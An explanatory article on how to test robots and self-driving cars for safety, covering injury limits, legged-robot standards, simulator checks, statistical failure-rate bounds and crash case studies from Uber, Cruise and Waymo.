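Some of the limits come from a study that DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small, angular plunger against the bodies of 100 volunteers to find out when the pressure became painful. People have different pain thresholds, so somebody had to choose a value from the range of results. A limit set at the median would already be painful for half of the volunteers.

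These experiments are most informative about slow clamping by a robot part with a fairly sharp edge. The limits for impacts and for pinching by blunt surfaces are estimates from older literature, and *A Statistical Model* calls them preliminary. A robot that passes a blunt-impact test has therefore met a less certain standard than one that passes a clamping test with an angular tool.

Some engineers think the limits are too strict. The Robot Report describes how researchers at Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, ran collision tests on volunteers to find limits that would protect people without making robots too slow to be useful. The researchers wanted to predict bruises and swelling as well as pain. There is a good case for allowing a brief, harmless knock in a factory where trained adults have agreed to work beside the robot. The case is much weaker in a park, where a five-year-old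 has not agreed to any contact and the robot may reach their face.

### What the new walking tests measure

Legged robots need additional tests because they can fall on people as well as collide with them. In July 2026 ISO approved ISO 18646-5, which describes how to test legged robots' movement. According to ISO's summary of the final draft, the standard mainly covers robots with two, four or more legs and lets users choose which tests to run.

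Qiao Bo, who leads the ISO study group on legged robots, told China's *Economic Daily* (2026) that manufacturers used to test in their own ways, so nobody could compare their results. Walking on flat ground, climbing slopes, crossing obstacles and withstanding knocks place different demands on a robot. In a CCTV report, Li (2026) adds stairs and says the standard also assesses how well a robot perceives its surroundings and makes decisions. The standard's official title and summary mention only locomotion, so a buyer shouldn't assume a robot tested under it has shown good judgement.

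Organisers of the World Humanoid Robot Games scored events with the standard's methods before its publication, and a Chinese certification scheme has adopted some of its measures. But according to its official scope, the standard is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements" (ISO, 2026). ISO's safety standard for walking industrial robots is a separate document, which was still a draft when this one came out.

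Performance tests and safety tests measure different things. Suppose a humanoid climbs a flight of stairs 20 times and falls once. Its success rate in a performance test is 95%, but a safety tester would want to know which way it fell, how far it slid, whether it gave any warning, and whether it would have landed on someone two steps below. A second humanoid that falls twice in 20 climbs, but always sits down first, might be safer even though it would score only 90%.

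The performance tests still help the safety tester because they show where a robot begins to lose its balance. If it stays upright on a 10-degree slope but falls on a 15-degree one, the tester can focus on slopes in between and keep people well away from the robot during the runs.

### Check the simulator against the robot

The more closely a simulation resembles the real robot and its surroundings, the more informative it is. Pasch and colleagues cite research that used even crude simulations to find many faults in robot software. A programming error such as the packing arm's three-second limit would appear in almost any simulator, because it depends only on timing. Pasch and colleagues haven't yet compared their simulated results with tests on a physical TurtleBot, so the 61% pass rate may not apply to a real one.

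CORE and Agarwal's filter both prevented most problems in simulation and on a real robot, which is encouraging. But the simulated and physical tests used different scenarios, and Agarwal also measured harm differently in each. The similar overall results therefore don't prove that a simulator can predict which scenarios will go wrong on a physical robot.

To find that out, a tester has to run the same scenarios in simulation and on the physical robot, then compare the results for each scenario. But a high rate of agreement can still mislead. Suppose the packing arm is actually unsafe in 5 out of 100 scenarios, and the warehouse can choose between two simulators.

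| Result | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 95 | 85 |
| Unsafe in both | 0 | 5 |
| Unsafe only in simulation | 0 | 10 |
| Unsafe only on the real arm | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement | 95% | 90% |

Simulator B is much better for choosing which scenarios to run on the real arm, because it misses no dangerous ones. Its ten false alarms take the tester some time to check on the arm. Simulator A agrees with the real arm more often, but it misses every dangerous scenario and would get the same score by labeling every scenario safe.

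Testers who rerun only simulated failures on the real robot will never discover that they have simulator A, because it produces no failures to rerun. They also need to rerun some passes. With two hours on the packing arm and two minutes per run, a tester could spend 30 runs on scenarios that failed in simulation, 15 on those that only just passed and 15 on passes chosen at random. If the arm fails in one of the randomly chosen scenarios, the simulator is leaving something out.

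The cause may be the physics, such as a load that swings more than the model predicts. With a learned controller, the images matter just as much. If the simulator's images differ slightly from the real camera's, the effect in every run could be much like that of moving the camera in the LIBERO-Plus tests. The difference could make a safe controller look dangerous, or hide a fault that appears only in the warehouse's lighting.

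A physical test area can leave out real conditions too. In a closed-off part of the Ulm underpass, the sweeping robot cleaned up all ten coffee spills. When Memmesheimer and colleagues tested it again in the underpass the following June, it spread the coffee over the floor. In Stuttgart, the litter lay on artificial grass on top of concrete. In a real park in Munich, the robot couldn't suck up some bottle caps stuck in the turf, and it missed other litter because it steered around people. Apart from the risk of someone slipping on the coffee, none of these failures would have hurt anyone. But real grass can also change how a wheel grips, and the panel had measured the robot's stops only on the artificial lawn.

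## Work out what a run of passes proves

Suppose the packing arm passes all 20 runs of one scenario. The tester can't conclude that it never fails there, but can rule out a high failure rate. Let $p$ be the chance that a run fails, and assume that $p$ stays the same and that no run affects another. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the value of $p$ that would make such a streak a one-in-20 event:

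$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of $1-p$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, as Painsky (2022) explains in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*.

| Runs, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
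|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |

Pasch and colleagues planned 20 repetitions of each configuration. Even if all 20 passed, the true failure rate could still be one in seven.

"95% confidence" means that an arm with a higher failure rate than the table gives would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every run. It doesn't mean that the arm has a 95% chance of being as safe as the table suggests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two are very different. If 100 companies each ran 300 tests on an arm that fails in 1% of runs, about five would see no failures. Those five could each report 95% confidence that their arm fails in less than 1% of runs, and all five would be wrong.

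The formula changes slightly if a run fails. With one failure in 300 runs, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester needs 473 runs with no more than one failure to get back to 1%. Restarting the count from zero after each failure is unreliable because an unrepaired arm can eventually pass by chance. An arm that fails once in 100 runs will produce 300 passes in a row after about 1,900 runs on average, which takes less than three days of nonstop testing at two minutes per run.

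### Five hundred passes that don't prove 0.6%

Running each of the packing arm's 25 pairwise scenarios 20 times gives 500 runs. If the arm passes them all, its makers might advertise a failure rate below 0.6%. That would be correct if the warehouse contained only those 25 situations and each occurred equally often.

Suppose instead that one of them, an adult walking up at normal speed, accounts for 60% of real encounters. An arm that fails that scenario 13.9% of the time and never fails the others has a 5% chance of passing all 500 runs. In the warehouse it would fail in 8.3% of encounters, 14 times the advertised figure. *TeraSim* (2025) makes the same objection to self-driving crash rates based on predefined scenarios, because those scenarios don't occur as often in the tests as in traffic.

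Real encounters will also include some that aren't among the 25. If 2% of real encounters involve someone on a ladder, for example, the 500 passes provide no evidence about those, and the arm could fail in every one.

If the arm behaves the same way every time a scenario is repeated, as it would with a systematic failure, the 19 repeats of each scenario add no information, and the tester has only 25 results. Even if those 25 scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, the bound would be about 11%. To justify a bound of 0.6%, the tester could draw 500 encounters at random from a record of everyone who passes the arm, and run each one once.

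Runs can also influence each other in less obvious ways. A motor that warms up during a long session may brake a little worse with each run. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent and finds that consecutive failures require more testing afterward to restore confidence.

### When harm is rare

For a robot that runs continuously, the same rule applies to hours. To show with 95% confidence that it causes harm less than once in a million hours, its owner needs about three million hours without harm. That would take one robot 342 years, or a thousand robots 125 days. Because testing takes so long, engineers calculate a stop's performance level from data on its parts instead of waiting for it to fail.

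The 125-day figure holds only if the thousand robots are alike and work in the full range of conditions. If they all run from May to August, nobody will have tested them around people in thick winter coats. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), all the hours must also come from the same version of the software.

The time needed also depends on which hours the owner counts. People spend only about 122 hours a year in the packing arm's outer zone. If the claim is about harm per hour with someone nearby, a thousand such arms would need almost 25 years to collect enough hours to support it.

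The best-known calculation of this kind is about cars. By 2016, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how many miles would be enough to show that such cars are safe, using the record of human drivers as their benchmark. The table gives their answers for 95% confidence.

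| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that the cars are 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

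The second row applies the rule of three. The third is much larger because the cars would have to kill about 96 people before testers could estimate their death rate to within 20%. The last row assumes that the cars are 20% better and gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

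Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. Fleet size was part of the obstacle, since three thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But the lower the target rate, the more miles developers need to prove that a car meets it.

### Count milder events

Counting a more common event can shorten the test. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and air bags keep most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. He put the requirement at about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

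This assumes that the share of crashes that are fatal stays the same. A driverless car might have far fewer bumps in car parks but just as many high-speed collisions, and its crash count would make it look safer than it is. For the packing arm, the tester could count how often it touches someone lightly. If the warehouse later fits a gripper with sharp edges, the number of touches may not change, but more of them will cause injuries.

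A badly chosen substitute measure of safety can be worse than none. Companies that test self-driving cars have reported how often the human driver takes over. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat this number as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and be slower to notice when they should step in. A company could also reduce the number of takeovers without making the car safer.

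Near misses are another possible substitute. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that estimates of very rare crashes remain noisy even with enormous amounts of data, and proposes simulating how near misses could have ended differently. This works only if the simulator correctly predicts what would have happened next.

### Make dangerous situations more common

Importance sampling keeps the original question but changes what happens in the tests. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. Let $P(x)$ be how often situation $x$ occurs in real use and $q(x)$ how often it occurs in the tests. If $F_i$ is 1 when run $i$ fails and 0 when it passes, the estimated failure rate is

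$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a running child appears in one of every 10,000 encounters with the packing arm. The tester simulates 1,000 encounters and puts a running child in half of them. The arm hits the child in 30 of those 500 runs and passes all 500 runs without a child. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or six per million encounters. With ordinary random sampling, the tester would have needed about 167,000 encounters on average to see one failure.

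The estimate depends on how often children appear. If they appear once in 1,000 encounters, the failure rate is ten times as high. The estimate also assumes that the danger lies with running children. The 500 passes without a child rule out only failure rates above about 0.6% in those encounters, which is 1,000 times the estimate. If the arm has a fault that affects one adult in 2,000, the tester will probably miss it and report a failure rate that is far too low. This illustrates the theorem by Weng and colleagues that no order of testing is better on average for someone who knows nothing about the robot.

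*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling in simulated traffic. At each moment, the software works out which nearby car is most likely to cause a crash and makes that car's dangerous moves more frequent, while the other cars drive normally. Part II (2026) tests Autoware.Universe, open-source software for self-driving cars, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site in Michigan. The estimated crash rate is 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

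A crash every 332 miles isn't rare, so ordinary simulated driving would have exposed the problem quickly too. The result doesn't show how well the method would work on a car as safe as a human driver, who crashes about once every 333,000 miles. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had listed. In one, the car replanned its path around another vehicle in a small roundabout and got stuck, but only when the two were in a particular position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

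The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is less impressive because Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes to match real crash statistics. The car's software also received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the test left out every failure that begins with a camera or laser scanner missing something. To test a warehouse robot this way, the tester would need an equally detailed model of how people walk, reach and stumble around it, and would have to build most of that model from scratch.

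### Start from what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before its first mile, but Zhao and colleagues include that knowledge. Suppose checks on the design make engineers 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To be cautious, Zhao and colleagues treat the remaining 10% as the chance that the car is only about as safe as a human, which is the hardest case to rule out by driving.

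The starting odds in favour of the safer car are then 9 to 1. 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test drive has to multiply the odds by 2.1. A car 100 times safer than a human has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. The first chance is 2.1 times the second, so 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million, are enough. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million miles by the same calculation.

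The answer depends heavily on the starting confidence. At 70%, it would be about 194 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on how many similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They think the strongest case is a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional means.

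The packing arm's scanner stop is a subsystem of this kind, so the tester can start with high confidence that it will work when people walk into the arm's path. The tester would have to start with much lower confidence about items falling from the gripper.

The method makes testing practical for less demanding claims. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs and needs to fail less than once in 1,000 miles. If engineers start out 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. No amount of driving would support a claim stricter than one failure in 10,000 miles, because the engineers' starting beliefs don't cover rates below that. In a later mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind this approach accepts that strong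 claims "remain hard to prove" and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one.

### Map where the robot is safe

A warehouse owner can't tell from a single failure rate which conditions to avoid. If the packing arm fails in 1% of encounters, all the failures might involve loads over 4 kilograms, in which case the owner could prevent them by limiting the load. Weng, Castillo and colleagues developed a way to find such limits and tried it on simulated legged robots (*On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, 2022).

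They first divide the possible situations into a grid. In one test, a situation consisted of the robot's current walking speed and the speed it was told to reach, in steps of 0.2 metres per second. The software starts a run from a randomly chosen point on the grid. If the robot falls, the software removes the points the robot passed through, along with any others from which earlier runs had led there, and starts counting again. It stops when enough runs in a row have passed without leaving the remaining area, which is then called an almost safe set. With $\varepsilon$ as the highest acceptable failure rate and $\beta$ as the acceptable chance of being wrong, the number of passes required is

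$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This rearranges the zero-failure bound. Weng and colleagues chose 2% for $\varepsilon$ and 0.1% for $\beta$, which requires 342 passes. In three sets of tests on one controller for the humanoid robot Digit, the whole search averaged 619 runs, including about 116 that ended in a fall or failed to start. Each run lasted at most ten seconds, so the total is under two hours of simulated walking.

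Restarting the count is easier to justify here than in the earlier example, because the software has removed part of the area each time. But every restart is another chance to pass by luck. With around 100 restarts, the chance of wrongly accepting some area could in principle approach 10%, though most of the rejected areas probably failed too often to come close to 342 passes.

The maps showed differences that a single rate would hide. One controller for Digit and one for the two-legged Cassie had safe areas of similar size, but one coped well with sudden acceleration and the other with sudden braking. With another controller, Cassie stayed upright when its target speed alternated slowly or very quickly, but fell at frequencies in between. Digit's factory software had a similar problem on the physical robot when someone moved the joystick back and forth. An update apparently fixed it.

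The method assumes that the robot behaves similarly at points between those on the grid. Liu and colleagues make a related assumption in a separate test of basic driving skills. They assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass slightly different ones, and they allow smaller differences for harder cases. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

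A robot that passes tests at two speeds can still fail at a speed between them. Weng and colleagues describe a legged robot that withstood repeated pushes for at least 100 trials when stepping on the spot and when walking at 0.4 metres per second, but fell in two out of five trials at 0.2. A tester who had tried only the first two speeds would have wrongly included 0.2 in the safe range. Testing at smaller intervals helps, but the number of test points multiplies with every added factor, such as slope or load.

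The 2% is also an average over the points in the area, not over real use. One fall in 50 is far too many for a humanoid next to people. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, at the same confidence, would take about 6,900 passes in a row.

### Estimate what the list is missing

None of these calculations covers a kind of situation that never came up in the tests. In an example Painsky gives, New Zealand recorded 58 new cancers among Maori women under 30 in 2006, covering 37 of the 75 types in the study. The other 38 types could still occur but were too rare to appear among 58 cases.

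For a single kind that the tester has named in advance, the rule of three still works. If none of 10,000 people who passed the packing arm used a wheelchair, wheelchair users probably make up less than 0.03% of encounters. For kinds that nobody has thought of, testers can use a rule that Alan Turing and Irving Good worked out at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Let $N$ be the number of encounters so far and $f_1$ the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is approximately

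$$\frac{f_1}{N}$$

Suppose the warehouse logs 10,000 encounters, and 12 kinds appear exactly once, among them a man walking backwards with a trolley and a woman carrying a ladder. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This works because any of the 10,000 encounters could have come last, and it would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere among the other 9,999, which is true of exactly 12. At 300 encounters a day, the arm should meet something new about every three days.

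A new kind of encounter isn't necessarily dangerous. If the arm handles 99 out of 100 new kinds safely, the chance of harm from them is about 12 in a million encounters. But the tester has no direct evidence for the figure of 99, because new kinds are by definition untested.

A kind of encounter that has appeared only once or twice is hardly better understood than one that has never appeared, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the rule to situations that a machine-learning system has met too rarely to handle reliably. If seven kinds appeared exactly twice in the warehouse log, the chance that the next encounter is of a kind seen only once before is about $2 \times 7/10{,}000$, or 0.14%. Adding the chance of a new kind brings the total to 0.26%.

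The rule is reliable only if the next encounter comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so a summer log can't predict what December's temporary staff will do. Encounters must also be independent. If a school class visits one afternoon, "child" appears 30 times in the log, and the rule counts children as a familiar sight although they came only once. The tester could reduce this error by counting the visit as one encounter. Scenarios that someone designed or searched for aren't a random sample, so the rule can't estimate what a set of 25 such tests has missed.

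Chance also matters when the count is small, and could easily have produced seven or 17 single appearances instead of 12. *NOVA* (2026) gives a general guarantee with an error on the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about one percentage point for 10,000 encounters. If no kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, yet a kind that turns up once in 50,000 encounters has an 82% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000.

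The tester's definition of a "kind" has the largest effect on the estimate. If "person with an object" is one kind, the man with the trolley and the woman with the ladder both belong to it, and the estimate falls. If every combination of clothing, speed and object is a separate kind, almost every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The tester has to define the kinds before looking at the log, based on what could change the arm's behaviour. Encounters that the sensors missed won't be in the log, and a person the scanner fails to detect is the one the arm is most likely to hit.

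## Find the failures that the scenario list missed

Other people may have recorded an encounter that is missing from a robot's own log. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally. By January 2026, these cameras had recorded 23 illegal passes by Waymo's driverless taxis, according to Education Week (2026). Some happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem.

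Companies have probably tested driverless cars in more scenarios than any other robot. In the United States, companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, so outsiders can compare what the testers expected with what happened on the road.

### How far cars resemble other robots

Like many newer robots, driverless cars combine learned software with hand-written rules. Their testers also write scenarios, run most of them in simulation and later encounter situations they hadn't thought of.

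But cars have advantages that other robots lack. Roads have lane markings and a common set of rules, and there are records of how often human drivers crash. A fleet also gains experience quickly. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA (2025). The packing arm spends only about 122 hours a year with people in its outer zone, but it works in one aisle, so its tester has a better chance of listing nearly everything that happens there.

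Household robots face a wider range of situations. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives a new request while still holding a hot drink. So although the cases below are good evidence of how a scenario list can fail, we can't use them to estimate how often a kitchen robot would hurt someone.

### A pedestrian without a goal

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named her distraction as the probable cause. But the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated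 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software predicted an object's path partly from a typical goal for its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could still predict that they would cross if it tracked them steadily as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, but switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time. The software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking across the road.

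Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The situation was therefore on the company's list of hazards, but the software's rules for predicting movement represented it badly. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times without exposing the fault, perhaps because attentive operators braked in time or because the software identified most other jaywalkers correctly.

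The braking rules made the crash worse. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software waited one second whenever it would have to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increase the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software slowed the car only gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 miles per hour. If it had begun braking immediately, within the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. Letting the braking build up four times as fast, as Uber later did, would also have made little difference if the delay had stayed. Both changes together would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles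 per hour, but a tester who tried them one at a time could have dismissed both.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber then simulated the crash with the new software. The simulated car identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

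### Stopped, then moving again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Collisions in general were on Cruise's list of scenarios, with a sensible rule for what the car should do next. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the software wrongly registered a collision from the side, so it applied the rule to the wrong information and chose to pull over.

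The first part of the crash was a different kind of failure. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision. But it did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. Cruise staff later called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the software to keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash, which suggests that their scenario list did not include one. Yet the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

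It is also hard to turn this crash into a test. The recall report describes the pedestrian as thrown onto the ground in front of the robotaxi, while Koopman says she was at least partly on its hood before it ran over her. A tester who worked only from the recall report would place a dummy flat on the road and might never reproduce the contact that caused the collision software's error. It would be better to test both versions and vary the height and angle at which the car hits the person.

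Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving as much as Waymo's did in late 2025 would cover that distance in 5 to 50 weeks. A small test fleet might not encounter the fault for years, but a large service almost certainly would.

Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests a more general precaution: after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving. That would probably have prevented the dragging, as long as the worker understood what had happened.

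### The school bus that the car thought it was blocking

Drivers in Texas have to stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but in late 2025 some of them started driving again while the bus's stop arm was still out.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from two reasonable aims, which were to wait for school buses and to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The cars already had both features when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. In some encounters, the new software calculated that the car was blocking the bus, so the car drove past the bus to get out of its way.

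Stopping for a school bus was therefore on the list, and the cars had apparently done it correctly until an update elsewhere in the software interfered. The packing arm's three-second limit is a similar fault, since in both cases a rule works until another rule changes the conditions. A test that ended when the car stopped would also have missed the problem, so the run has to continue until the bus retracts its stop arm, and the pass/fail rule has to cover the whole wait.

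Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions linked to the fault. The company considered the update sufficient and declined a request by Texas authorities to suspend its service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

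On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident and does not yet give a probable cause.

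On those facts, the car might have passed every scenario that Waymo built from the autumn incidents, because this time the wrong information came from a person. Since remote workers can give wrong answers, testers have to include them in the scenario, with the same camera view and time pressure as in real use, and measure how often they answer correctly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to decide whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). A query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's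 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

The fix may have reduced the problem even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If 60 out of 100 incidents happened in that second period, the weekly number would have fallen by nearly three quarters. NHTSA may have stopped counting earlier, and school holidays and fleet size also affect the comparison. But any incident after the update shows that the cars could still pass a stopped bus. Waymo's figure is also limited, because citations cover only the cases in which the police took action.

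### A good average can hide a bad fault

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, which is enough for a firm comparison with human drivers on injuries but not on deaths.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published such a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on similar types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. For collisions between vehicles at junctions, the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

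That is strong evidence of a better overall record, though the choice of human benchmark matters. People don't report every minor crash, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless researchers correct for it. But the human average also includes drunk drivers and badly maintained cars, so a company's cars can beat that average without being safer than a sober driver in a new car. The company's own employees also wrote the study, although the crash data came from reports that companies have to file with NHTSA.

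The comparison also ended almost seven months before the release that caused the school-bus fault. Data from newer miles might not reveal the fault either. Waymo received its 12 citations in about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles, and none of the incidents caused a collision, so none would raise an injury rate.

Even an average injury rate can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose a fleet causes 38 injuries per 100 million miles, about half of Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers, and a new fault injures two children over the same distance. The total rises to 40, which is still about half the human figure. The company could truthfully say that its cars are safer than human drivers, even though parents could reasonably demand that it fix the fault immediately.

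### From an incident to a new test

The packing arm's owner can begin by recording every emergency stop, dropped load and human intervention, as well as injuries. For each event, the software could save its version number and the data from 30 seconds before and after. The owner also needs a source that doesn't depend on the arm's sensors, such as a separate camera or staff reports. Austin's bus cameras provided this kind of independent record for Waymo, although nobody installed them to test its cars.

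If an incident could have hurt someone, the owner should reduce the danger without waiting for engineers to find the cause. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. That would have removed those hours from the cars' operating domain. The warehouse could fence the arm or limit its speed during the investigation.

Engineers then rebuild the incident as a concrete scenario and check that the old software fails it. If the old software passes, the reconstruction is missing something. After repairing the software, they run the same scenario again and then vary the speeds, positions and timing. Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017) warns that developers can fix one error in a neural network without knowing whether very similar errors remain. Uber's successful simulation of the Tempe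 crash covered one woman on one path, and a more convincing repair would also handle someone who walks faster, pauses halfway or pushes a pram.

According to the article, developers who can see the tests will keep correcting or retraining the software until it passes them all, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how the robot will handle new situations. A tester can keep some variations secret and use them only to judge a release. Once the developers have seen a failed scenario and repaired the software to pass it, that scenario becomes an ordinary repeat test and the tester needs a new secret one.

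Releasing an update to a few robots first limits the harm from a new fault, but it finds only common faults quickly. Suppose an update causes one illegal pass every 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, a company needs 3.6 million miles without such a pass to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers that distance in less than two weeks, but if only a tenth of the cars have the update, it takes 18 weeks.

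### How much old evidence survives an update

Running every test again after each change is safest, but it may be too expensive on a physical robot. How much of the earlier evidence the tester can keep depends on how many situations the change can affect. Let $p$ be the highest plausible failure rate from the old tests, $q$ the share of encounters that the change can affect, and $r$ the highest plausible failure rate of the new software in those encounters. Then

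$$p_{\text{new}} \le p + q\,r$$

Suppose the packing arm's only failures in 3,000 randomly chosen encounters were loads it dropped because of the three-second limit. The rule of three puts the rate of all other failures below 0.1%. Engineers then raise the limit to six seconds. That should affect only the encounters in which a person slows down a transfer, about 12 of the 300 each day, or 4%. The tester runs 300 encounters of this kind and the arm passes them all, so $r$ is 1%. The new bound is 0.1% plus 4% of 1%, or 0.14%.

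At two minutes per run, the 300 tests take 10 hours. Reaching the same bound without the old evidence would take about 2,100 random encounters, or three days of nonstop testing. (The combined bound is slightly less certain. Each part has a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they give at least 90% confidence.)

With a retrained controller, any encounter could turn out differently, so $q$ is 100%. The formula then gives a worse bound than the new tests alone would, and the tester needs about 3,000 new random encounters to get the bound back to 0.1%. The old recordings are still useful as scenarios, but the old passes don't count for the new controller. A fixed program has an advantage here, because engineers can often show that a change leaves most of its behaviour unchanged.

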